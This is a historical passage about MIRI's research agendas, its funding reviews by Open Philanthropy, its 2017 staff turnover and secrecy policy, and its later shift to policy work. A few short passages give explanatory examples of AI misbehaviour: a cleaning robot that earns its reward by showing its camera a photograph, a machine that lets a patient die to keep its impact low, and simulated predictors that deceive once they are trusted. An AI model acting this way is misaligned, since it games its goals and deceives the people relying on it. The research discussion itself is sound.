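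One of the two advisors thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The other thought it was about as promising as most of the proposals they had seen.

### The papers that led to logical induction

Garrabrant's *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. One outside reviewer was enthusiastic about the general subject but asked why the particular properties the paper proves were desirable. The reviewer also noted that the method's running time is doubly exponential. A quantity that grows this way, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, passes four billion when *n* is 5. Someone who had to stop the program early would have a number but probably no way to tell how close it was to the final answer.

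Soares replied that nobody at MIRI intended the algorithm for practical use. He considered any method that a computer could run in principle to be progress, because existing theories of ideal reasoning describe something no computer can run. Another outsider wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them.

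The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, concerns a program that predicts the results of longer and longer computations and may not receive the correct answers for a very long time. The paper got the worst reviews. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce them and a month or two to write a correct proof, because the published one had gaps. This reviewer also thought it odd, perhaps self-defeating, to assume unlimited computing power in a theory about limited computing power.

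The gaps suggest that the result was harder to get right than the first estimate implies, but that does not help MIRI much. Before the review, Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. He later conceded the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Soares defended the unusual setup, saying that the standard forecasting method the reviewer recommended fails on an example in the paper.

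Soares did not think either paper was very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the conflict between their methods, which had led Garrabrant to logical induction. A reviewer who read one of the papers and asked how hard its theorem was to prove would easily miss the conflict. One advisor did notice it in a MIRI blog post, thought it might be more interesting than the paper, and could imagine it leading to something more exciting.

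When it announced the grant, MIRI said that logical induction made it more confident than the reviewers were that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. Soares wrote that the reviewers might not have seen this because the papers explained it badly, or because the importance of the results was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone. Open Philanthropy reserved judgment on logical induction until it could read a finished paper.

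### What MIRI had predicted

Beckstead asked Soares for his predictions before the reviews began. Soares gave the chance that an outside reviewer would consider each paper bad, mediocre ("meh") or good. The last column summarises the reviewers' response, using Open Philanthropy's own summary for Kosoy's draft because its reviews are not public.

| Paper | Bad | Mediocre | Good | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
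| Fallenstein and Kumar, on self-reference | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |

Soares was right about the general tone of the reviews but too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar. He had also predicted specific complaints, such as that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications from its field. He and his colleagues told Open Philanthropy that reviewers without time for much longer discussions would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress.

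Eliezer Yudkowsky had also warned against judging the work by how hard it looked. He thought the useful part of a solution would usually have a simple core, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." In his view a difficult proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused.

Predicting bad reviews is not evidence that the research was good. Researchers would expect a cool reception if their work was excellent but unfamiliar, or if it was mediocre and they knew how academics had received it before. The prediction matters only if the reviewers would have reacted the same way to both kinds of work, and Dewey later gave a good reason to doubt that. The reviewers had mostly described the papers' aims accurately and had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, so they were not simply dismissing whatever looked strange.

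### The comparison with a graduate student

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda. It compared all the work under review to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

This was a harsh judgment for an institute with a budget of nearly $2 million a year, although it applied only to a selection of MIRI's work. Soares counted ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

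Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the comparison was unfair for another reason. MIRI had been turning vague problems into mathematical ones, and once somebody has done that well, solving them may not be technically hard. He found it plausible that the work matched the output of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but thought Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard.

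Steinhardt answered that he and other reviewers cared a great deal about whether MIRI was asking the right mathematical questions, citing the outsider who had asked why anyone should want the properties in *Inductive Coherence*. This is a strong reply, because a new definition is valuable only if it captures something important about the original problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the reviewers had considered this more than he had thought, but he still preferred to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt where its researchers could not yet explain themselves clearly.

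### Whether the research would make AI safer

The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the risks from advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within twenty years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the research's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought that versions of the research could be quite valuable if pursued effectively.

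One advisor expected advanced systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use logic only when convenient, in which case the difficulties Gödel found in formal proof would hardly matter. Soares replied that rules of thumb are approximations, and that if the ideal version of a method breaks down when it reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too. Another advisor suggested that a machine could judge its own reliability as people do, by looking at evidence such as its past mistakes. Soares mostly agreed, since people do manage to trust themselves, and said MIRI was trying to make the idea precise.

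Neither Soares nor Open Philanthropy's advisors expected the people who built the first smarter-than-human machines to understand very well how those machines reasoned. Soares thought this would make the machines much harder to align than the advisors thought it would. He also thought basic research was more likely than they did to change which kind of advanced AI people built first. He believed these two disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities.

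MIRI needed to be right about the danger and about whether theory could change what engineers built. If Soares was right only about the danger, his researchers would have understood the problem without being able to do much about it.

In October 2016 Soares said that he and Christiano disagreed in an important way about how difficult it is to align a poorly understood system. He added that some of the other advisors did not see this as a central reason to accept or reject MIRI's approach. Christiano still tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy noted that he had thought about these subjects the longest and might understand the work's value better than the others. He had also worked with MIRI on several results, and people tend to think well of problems they have chosen to work on.

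### The decision to give $500,000

Because of its doubts about the research, Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant it had considered, $1.5 million a year for two years, but it thought it could justify any yearly amount from nothing up to that figure. It chose $500,000 for one year as the amount that best expressed its attitude. This was about what it expected to give good but not top academic researchers in the field, although it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth that much.

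One reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI anything was that the reviewers might be wrong. MIRI had also worked on these risks for many years when hardly anyone else did, and its research was less likely than most to attract other funders. Open Philanthropy wanted more people and more varied ideas in the field, and it thought MIRI was especially good at noticing how standard approaches to safety could go wrong.

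Open Philanthropy also counted MIRI's past work in its favour. MIRI had been writing in depth about the alignment problem since at least 2001, and the advisors and grantmakers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also given substantial early help to the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. A smaller part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

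Besides doubting the research, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It also objected that nobody at MIRI except Taylor had much practical machine learning experience, though Patrick LaVictoire had worked on machine learning at Quixey.

Soares thought most of the reviewers' criticisms were reasonable and accepted some of the blame for the misunderstandings. When Dewey asked which specific failures each piece of research would prevent, Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI believed, and Soares saw how many of his explanations had failed. His account makes the reviewers' verdict on the research's relevance somewhat less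 reliable. But if MIRI could not explain its reasoning to someone who spent 100 hours on it, it was unlikely to persuade many busy academics.

### What individual donors decided

MIRI was raising money from the public that autumn, and some of its supporters may have taken the review as a warning. Late in October, Soares said the fundraiser had brought in perhaps 35 to 60 percent of what he would have expected from earlier years. He worried that donors thought Open Philanthropy would now meet MIRI's funding needs, or that it wanted them to give less. A sceptical reader suggested that donors had read the review and become less enthusiastic. Neither Soares nor the reader had evidence of what donors were thinking, and many donors did give in December.

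Several people recommended MIRI to other donors that winter, and MIRI later thanked Cotton-Barratt, the investment analyst Ben Hoskin, Dewey and Beckstead. Dewey and Beckstead had just investigated MIRI very critically, but their support is less surprising given that Open Philanthropy described the organisations on its staff's list as "reasonably strong options", not outright recommendations.

Cotton-Barratt gave to MIRI for the first time, although he was still not convinced that its agenda would solve the problem of AI safety. He was not convinced by any other agenda either, so he wanted people to pursue several. Universities and companies had begun to hire for safety work based on machine learning, and money was no longer the main shortage there. MIRI had missed its fundraising target and could use more money. He had also seen MIRI's researchers fail to explain an idea to him and then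 succeed more than a year later. For example, he had once thought decision theory had little to do with AI safety, but now saw how it might matter.

Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, also donated and gave similar reasons. He wrote that he had not helped think through or decide its 2016 grant.

The sceptical reader instead bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research, with the money to go to a charity of the winner's choice. He lost to Carl Shulman, who gave the money to MIRI.

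### The grant of October 2017

Before that second decision, Dewey published an estimate of how useful MIRI's theoretical work might be. He gave it about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if the theory matured and researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for other approaches. He preferred training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, because a disastrous plan would then require a series of steps that people endorsed.

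Soares answered that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. Dewey thought there was a good chance that earlier AI systems would reveal some problems of this kind, though he was fairly sure that some failures would not appear early. The C example partly supports him, because programmers discovered the problem by using the language, but they have not been able to get rid of it.

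Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for this research and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. But in October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the earlier grant. The increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected, as in 2016 it had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth.

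Open Philanthropy made the large grant mainly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was highly regarded by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

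Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisors' opinions still left it doubtful about the value of MIRI's research. But it considered the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable "much more robust" than before.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The grant also depended on MIRI showing that it could raise the other half from other donors. Open Philanthropy usually avoided funding more than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation would not become too dependent on it.

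### How much one review can show

A single favourable review can support a claim as modest as Open Philanthropy's. If an excellent researcher with no obvious reason to flatter MIRI thinks highly of its best result, it is harder to argue that only people close to MIRI could value such work. A funder looking for rare, very large successes may reasonably give much more when a small chance of success gets somewhat bigger, while still expecting the research to fail.

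The review is much weaker evidence that MIRI's approach was right. Open Philanthropy did not publish the review or say how many experts it had consulted since 2016. A funder that keeps asking able people will probably find one who is enthusiastic about even mediocre work. When later asked how it had assessed the grant, Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, which it did not have permission to share. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewer expected logical induction to make AI safer or mainly admired the mathematics.

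In addition, the review assessed MIRI's best result, while the 2016 sample was meant to show what another researcher would contribute. An institute that has produced one excellent paper may not be able to produce more by hiring more people. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not normally make such a large grant because of one review, and said that MIRI's thoughtfulness, values and history had also influenced its decision.

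Specialists continued to disagree about this kind of research. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still ranked it among the most controversial approaches to AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019) and $7,703,750 in 2020, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. But Open Philanthropy saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before, and it let a committee decide the amounts.

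## The machine-learning agenda and the staff turnover of 2017

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research programme, a machine-learning agenda about systems like those engineers were already training. Three of the four researchers it had hired in 2015 worked on it. A little over a year later, two of them had left MIRI and the third was working at a university. By then MIRI was keeping more of its research private and had begun looking for software engineers as well as mathematicians.

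### A pessimistic assumption

Most problems in the agent foundations agenda would arise for any very capable reasoner, however it was built. Jessica Taylor recalled in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that, around March 2016, she thought safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning specifically. AAMLS was MIRI's abbreviation for the new programme. In machine learning, programmers show a system examples or reward it for good results instead of writing out the rules it will follow. An algorithm then adjusts the system until it performs well, often in ways nobody can explain.

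Taylor wrote the agenda with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, according to AI Watch, an online directory of people and projects in AI safety. They set out eight theoretical problems, assuming that highly capable AI would be, in MIRI's words, "qualitatively similar to present-day machine learning systems".

In a 2016 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI researcher called the scenario behind the machine-learning agenda "relatively pessimistic". In that scenario, people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before there was time for much alignment research, and the technology might be no more principled than the deep learning of the day. The researcher was still somewhat optimistic that a few such scenarios could end well.

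MIRI took up the machine-learning agenda to have something to offer if engineers went ahead without waiting for the theory to be finished, not because it expected machine-learning systems to be easy to align. Open Philanthropy's advisors thought the older agenda would be least useful in that situation.

### Three of the eight problems

MIRI (2016) mentioned environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimisation in its September newsletter. All three concern machines that do what their makers literally asked for and still cause harm.

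An environmental goal is a goal about the world, not about what a machine's sensors report. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever its camera shows a clean floor. The robot can earn the reward by cleaning, or by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. If it never has a photograph during training, a robot whose goal is a clean floor will behave the same as one whose goal is a camera image of a clean floor, and the company cannot tell which it has made. The difference appears only when the robot becomes able to do something new, such as hold up a photograph.

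Impact measures are meant to limit side effects. Someone who asks for coffee assumes that nobody will smash a vase to fetch it faster, but no designer could list everything a machine should leave alone. Researchers hope to find one general measure of how much an action changes the world, and to make the machine keep that number low. The obvious definitions have unwanted results. If every physical difference counts, the machine will avoid even stirring the air. If the machine tries to keep the future close to what it would have been anyway, it may cure a patient as instructed and then have a reason to let the patient die, because the patient would have died without the cure.

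Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without pushing it to an extreme. Taylor had begun work on it with her quantilizer, but researchers still needed a method that would keep working over many decisions.

People who have never heard of Gödel can follow all of these examples, which may have made the agenda easier to explain to machine-learning researchers, though it did not make the problems easier to solve. Garrabrant had reached logical induction by trying to reconcile two methods he could state exactly, but nobody had yet stated the new problems that precisely.

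### Half of the team

According to MIRI's *August 2016 Newsletter* (2016), half of the research team was to work on the new agenda from that month. That half consisted of Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Ryan Carey, a data scientist who joined in September, along with Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. Garrabrant, Benya and Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen were to work on the older agenda. Soares and Yudkowsky were to split their time between research and writing.

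The smaller machine-learning group was therefore vulnerable to departures. If a staff member working on agent foundations left, MIRI could promote one of several associates who had come to work on those problems. The machine-learning agenda was only a few months old and had no similar group of associates to draw on.

The agenda's first results were modest. MIRI ran three workshops on it in 2016. Taylor and Carey wrote about online learners, programs that keep learning from a stream of new data, and about how such programs might detect biases in that data. Taylor also analysed how errors could spread through a system of people who consult one another. Carey set up software for a project with LaVictoire, and MIRI's staff helped create safety tests for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for training AI systems.

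The researchers also spent time criticising a proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a student of Stuart Russell's at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell suggested that a machine would accept correction if it was unsure what people wanted and treated their behaviour as evidence of it. MIRI planned to publish its objections later in 2017.

In March 2017 Bourgon wrote that it "remains to be seen how tractable" the new problems were. On 21 March Soares predicted "limited" progress, the lowest of five grades, on error tolerance and value specification over the coming year. These two areas covered most of the machine-learning agenda. He based such predictions on how hard the problems looked and how many hours his researchers would spend on them, so he may already have expected his researchers to spend less time on the two areas.

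By April, Taylor was also studying a danger in Solomonoff induction with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting the future that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some of those programs might simulate creatures with goals of their own. The creatures could predict accurately until someone relied on them for an important decision, perhaps a long time later, and then give a false prediction that served their goals. MIRI noted that this work did not fit well under any heading of the agent foundations agenda, though it was closest to naturalized induction.

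### Arrivals and departures

Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff started as research fellows in the first two weeks of April 2017. Both came from Google, where Eisenstat had worked on building deep-learning models automatically and Herreshoff had been a software engineer for five years. At MIRI they expected to work on agent foundations, specifically logical uncertainty and the design of agents that reason about themselves.

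Three months later, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed them among four new full-time researchers, along with Benson-Tilsen and Demski, and reported that LaVictoire and Taylor had left. MIRI had first announced the changes on 4 July in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017).

Critch had partly left MIRI earlier. By March 2017 he had started what MIRI (2017) called a "two-year stint" at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's new institute, where he helped launch the research programme. He did not return to MIRI's team afterwards. Carey's post had a fixed term of one to two years, so it was due to end between September 2017 and September 2018. He later did AI safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

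MIRI had seven fellows and assistant fellows in March: Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant and Carey. The table shows how that number changed afterwards, assuming nobody else left.

| Period in 2017 | Joined | Left | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | – | – | 7 |
| April | Eisenstat, Herreshoff | – | 9 |
| May to July | Benson-Tilsen, Demski | LaVictoire, Taylor | 9 |
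| By December | Liptrap and Tarleton, as engineers | – | 9, and 2 engineers |

In March MIRI had expected to reach ten researchers within three or four months. It had nine in July, or eight without Critch, who was working mainly at Berkeley. The total may have reached ten or eleven for a few weeks if Benson-Tilsen and Demski arrived before the others left, but MIRI did not have a settled team of ten by its deadline. Counting the two engineers brings the December figure to eleven, or nine without Critch and Carey. Including the engineers is generous, since MIRI had set the goal in 2015 for core researchers.

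After two years, Garrabrant was the only one of the four researchers hired in 2015 who still worked full time at MIRI. The two who left had been central to the machine-learning agenda, while all four new fellows had collaborated with MIRI on agent foundations. MIRI said that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result.

MIRI gave the machine-learning agenda a lower priority, and all the staff who had mainly worked on it soon left. In December Garrabrant divided MIRI's recent agent foundations work into four parts: decision theory, models of the world, preventing a system from creating parts with goals of their own, and "robust delegation". Robust delegation is the problem of handing a task to another agent, such as an AI system, and being able to trust it. MIRI placed most of the machine-learning agenda in this last part, so the agenda became part of the programme it had been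 meant to complement.

Taylor said that her reasons for stopping work on the agenda were personal and that she did not speak for the others. Her departure and LaVictoire's do not show that the agenda was a mistake, because after about a year, part of it spent writing the agenda up, four people had barely begun on eight hard problems. But MIRI had not hired replacements to work on it, which suggests that its leaders thought they had better uses for new staff.

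### Shorter timelines

In a strategy post in April 2017, MIRI reported that its senior staff thought AGI was more likely to arrive soon than they had thought a year or two earlier. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory were openly trying to build it, more money and talent were entering the field, and laboratories looked more profitable.

MIRI's staff also drew a lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Within a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat weak professionals to dominating the best. The staff were struck by how few obstacles DeepMind had met in scaling up existing techniques, since they did not think AlphaGo contained a large new idea. This suggested to them that fewer conceptual breakthroughs might remain between those techniques and human ability in other areas.

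The revision was moderate. MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another, and together they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But MIRI concluded that few important newcomers would have time to enter the field, so relations with the existing laboratories mattered more. It was already working on a research project with DeepMind. MIRI also thought the first AGI was now more likely to share features with current machine learning.

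MIRI put its new effort into directions other than the machine-learning agenda, and Yudkowsky helped to develop these new directions. The second conclusion might have seemed a reason to continue the agenda, which assumed that advanced systems would resemble current ones. Because MIRI did not say publicly what the new directions were, an outsider cannot tell whether it found them more promising than the agenda's eight problems or had nobody left to work on those problems.

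### Research that MIRI did not publish

In April 2017 MIRI announced that unpublished research would become a larger part of its work. It said it would keep its new exploratory research private until at least late that year, and would decide in the autumn whether to make any of it public.

The main reason was that MIRI could not tell in advance whether the work would also help people build more capable AI. If it did, publishing would bring AGI closer and leave less time to make it safe. Where this was uncertain, MIRI preferred that research groups keep a result private unless they had a strong reason to share it. It also gave two smaller reasons. Researchers could think more freely if they did not have to weigh the dangers of each new result, and writing for outsiders took time, although MIRI admitted that the benefits often outweighed the time spent.

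Soares had accepted in 2015 that a good theory of logical uncertainty might speed up AI, and MIRI had published logical induction anyway. A year later, MIRI gave much more weight to the danger of speeding up AI. Each lost month matters more if time is short, so the change is at least consistent with the new timelines.

Keeping the programme private also made it harder for funders to assess MIRI's work and for MIRI to find new researchers. Open Philanthropy was reviewing its research again, and its advisors had already found much of the published work hard to value. MIRI had found most of its researchers by posting open problems and seeing who solved them, and it first noticed Eisenstat for refuting conjectures that Garrabrant shared. A private programme gave outsiders no such problems or conjectures to work on. MIRI was also cutting back on public events, holding fewer workshops than in 2015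 and 2016 and more internal retreats.

### The turn to engineers

In April MIRI began looking for interns to try out as programmers. They would quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, work the mathematicians mostly did not do. In its December fundraising post, MIRI named the first two engineers it had hired. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years working on Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, and had a mathematics doctorate on the theory behind a type of quantum computer. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, where LaVictoire had also worked, and had attended MIRI's first summer fellows program, where he studied the consequences of proposed AI goals.

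Both would have been unusual hires for a software company. MIRI looked mainly for programming skill and "value alignment", meaning that a candidate shared its aims. Both men had the sort of background that had already brought people to MIRI, but as engineers they could work on problems someone else had chosen. MIRI therefore thought it could add about ten research staff in two years, although it had long struggled to find a few independent researchers. It warned donors not to expect quick successes, since most experiments fail.

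MIRI explained the purpose of this work by reasoning backwards from a good future. People would need a long, stable period to work out what they wanted that future to be. Before that, someone would have to end the period in which any careless developer might build a catastrophic AI, and would probably do so with a powerful new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get such a technology soon enough was an AI system that performed a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, with no more ability than those tasks required.

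The system's developers would need to know what every important part was working on, which would be possible only if they had started with a kind of AI that people could understand. MIRI wanted to influence that early choice because it expected that most kinds of AI would take years to align once built, if they could be aligned at all.

MIRI wanted the system to be built by a project with tight security, trustworthy leaders and a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and it did not believe any existing project qualified. It also needed leading laboratories to take its advice. MIRI was on good terms with several of them and intended to share what it learned with them directly, which would have made publication less important. But it was asking them to give up methods that were very successful commercially for ones that did not yet exist.

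### Accounts of working at MIRI

In October 2021 Taylor described her time at the institute in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a long post on LessWrong. Much of the post is about the social circle around the two organisations, but it also covers research and secrecy.

She had enjoyed the work at first, because it turned interesting conversations into rigorous mathematics. She counted reflective oracles and logical induction among the best research she had done, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a doctorate. In her account, the atmosphere changed after MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues began to work on secret projects, and she learned "almost nothing" about them.

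According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also wanted to publish an estimate of when people would build advanced AI. Others discouraged her, arguing that discussing the subject seriously in public would make AI come sooner.

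Soares replied that he was sad her experience had been bad and that he valued her contributions, including the quantilizer. He believed she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them" but thought she had misunderstood several conversations. For example, she wrote that he often said "we" must use a limited AI to design the technology for making a digital copy of a human mind. He answered that this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered regular miscommunications like this in the period before she left.

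Soares also remembered the secrecy rules differently. He recalled that researchers themselves had wanted closed projects, and had then spent a great deal of time debating whether a project's leader could keep its results, direction and even list of members private. He said he had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to work. Taylor was sure she had heard leadership announce the rule at a meeting, because she had objected to it. She acknowledged that MIRI might have changed the rule afterwards and that not all of her colleagues remembered it.

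These versions differ less than they seem to, because a rule that began with some researchers' wishes could easily sound like an order to one who did not share them. In both versions, people in a team of about nine did not always know what the others were doing, which was a loss for a group whose best result had grown out of open discussion.

The advice against publishing a forecast also fits with MIRI's public statements about the danger of speeding up AI, but it goes further. MIRI's written policy concerned research results. Knowing a date for AGI wouldn't show anyone how to build it, so the argument for suppressing a forecast depends on a much less certain effect, that talking about the subject would attract more people or money to it.

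In a second post that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor added that the secrecy hid the information needed to judge whether it was necessary. This objection does not depend on whose memory was better. MIRI's policy was worth its drawbacks only if the private research could have helped someone build AGI, and most people had to take the leaders' word that it could.

She also recalled an exchange that seemed to imply MIRI already knew of a workable design. Soares denied claiming this. He remembered saying, in exasperation, that for all anyone knew the missing ideas were already in the published literature and somebody only had to put them together. Taylor corrected her post to say that he had not meant what she had inferred.

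Both were recalling conversations from four years earlier, and both had been involved in a disagreement. A colleague who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI wrote that their own experience was very different from Taylor's, but that this did not make her account false. Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as the work it had published before 2017. She had left before most of the private research was done, and acknowledged that her disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the decline.

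### From private research to public campaigning

The arrangement MIRI had introduced as temporary soon became normal. In 2018, according to Timelines Wiki, it adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy for much of its research, so researchers now needed a reason to publish.

The hiring drive went well. In the summer of 2018 MIRI announced two more engineers, Buck Shlegeris, who had been the first employee of the recruiting company Triplebyte, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on self-driving cars. Weinstein-Raun came to MIRI through one of the invitation-only workshops that MIRI and CFAR ran for people with strong engineering backgrounds. The two organizations' summer program for AI researchers drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 applications for 20 places a year earlier.

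By its December 2019 fundraiser, MIRI had doubled its research team in two years. If the team started with about ten people, MIRI had come close to its goal of adding ten more. It had overcome the shortage of researchers that held it back after 2015, largely by looking for a different kind of person.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI later described the programme as "engineering-heavy", but it had kept so much private that outsiders could not examine what had gone wrong. The ideas may have been poor, or good but too slow to work in the time MIRI thought was left. Soares had an incentive to present the result more favourably, so there is little reason to doubt that he and Yudkowsky had given up on it.

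Five months later, MIRI received its two largest gifts from individuals up to that time. MIRI reported in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that the investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017 had sent cryptocurrency, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave nearly $4.4 million. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the larger gift each year until 2025, which gave it several years to find a new plan.

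MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new strategy. It continued the agent foundations research and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, wrote up its reasons for thinking the world was in great danger, and helped to set up an office for other AI safety groups. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

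By then its researchers expected AGI much sooner than they had in 2017. In a poll that autumn, their median estimate was nine years away, or about 2032. MIRI had less hope that anybody would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it had expected. Lisa Thiergart, one of its staff, disagreed with the new order of priorities. She thought research was MIRI's longer-run advantage over other organisations, and that technical arguments would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

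In the summer of 2024, MIRI ended agent foundations, the programme that had outlasted the machine-learning agenda, and eliminated its team. Abram Demski (2024) reported this in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a little over a month after losing his job. He had spent much of the first half of the year in the discussions that led to the decision. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had moved its focus from technical research to communication and policy. Its main products were now the work of a technical governance team and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI (2025) presented both to donors as examples of what their money paid for.

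In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It set a goal of $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI called this its strongest fundraiser ever, which is true of the total. Excluding matching money, donors gave $1.8 million, compared with roughly $2.2 million in December 2017. About 195 of the 350 donors in 2025 were new.

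Two larger gifts followed early in 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to bring the fundraiser to its goal. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million, more than any single grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy while MIRI was mainly a research institute. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, and it said it could now hire with much more confidence.

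## Eliezer Yudkowsky's research and writing, 2014–2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and by 2017 nobody had worked there longer. He did not run it while Muehlhauser or Soares was director. Between 2014 and 2017 he wrote or co-wrote few technical papers, but he wrote extensively for readers outside the field and helped choose the problems his colleagues worked on.

### His position at the institute

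In July 2015 MIRI described Yudkowsky as a research fellow, the same post as Benya Fallenstein. When MIRI announced his paper on decision theory two years later, it called him a senior researcher. The executive director set the strategy, drew up the budgets and hired the staff. Yudkowsky did not become chair of the board until 2023.

Yudkowsky's standing at MIRI was higher than his title suggests. In 2016 MIRI paid him considerably more than Soares, his director. That October, Soares told questioners that he, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had drafted the 2014 research agenda, although the published overview lists only Soares and Fallenstein as authors.

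However, his colleagues did not treat his opinions as the institute's. In the same MIRI session on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone was troubled by Yudkowsky's view that relatively few animal species have conscious experiences. Rob Bensinger answered that he and other staff thought more species did, and that MIRI had no agreed view. Soares added that readers should not take posts on staff members' personal accounts as MIRI's position unless stated otherwise.

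In his June 2015 question session, Soares also said he did not necessarily endorse the details of the paper on "coherent extrapolated volition", one of Yudkowsky's best-known proposals. He called the paper, by then eleven years old, "fairly out of date". Under the proposal, an advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky had become more cautious himself, and wrote that the idea was too complicated for the first advanced AI anyone tried to build.

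### A small share of the papers

In 2014 Yudkowsky was one of MIRI's three researchers. He helped draft the agenda and wrote a report with Soares, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility, the problem of making machines that accept correction. They presented the report at a workshop at a major AI conference in January 2015.

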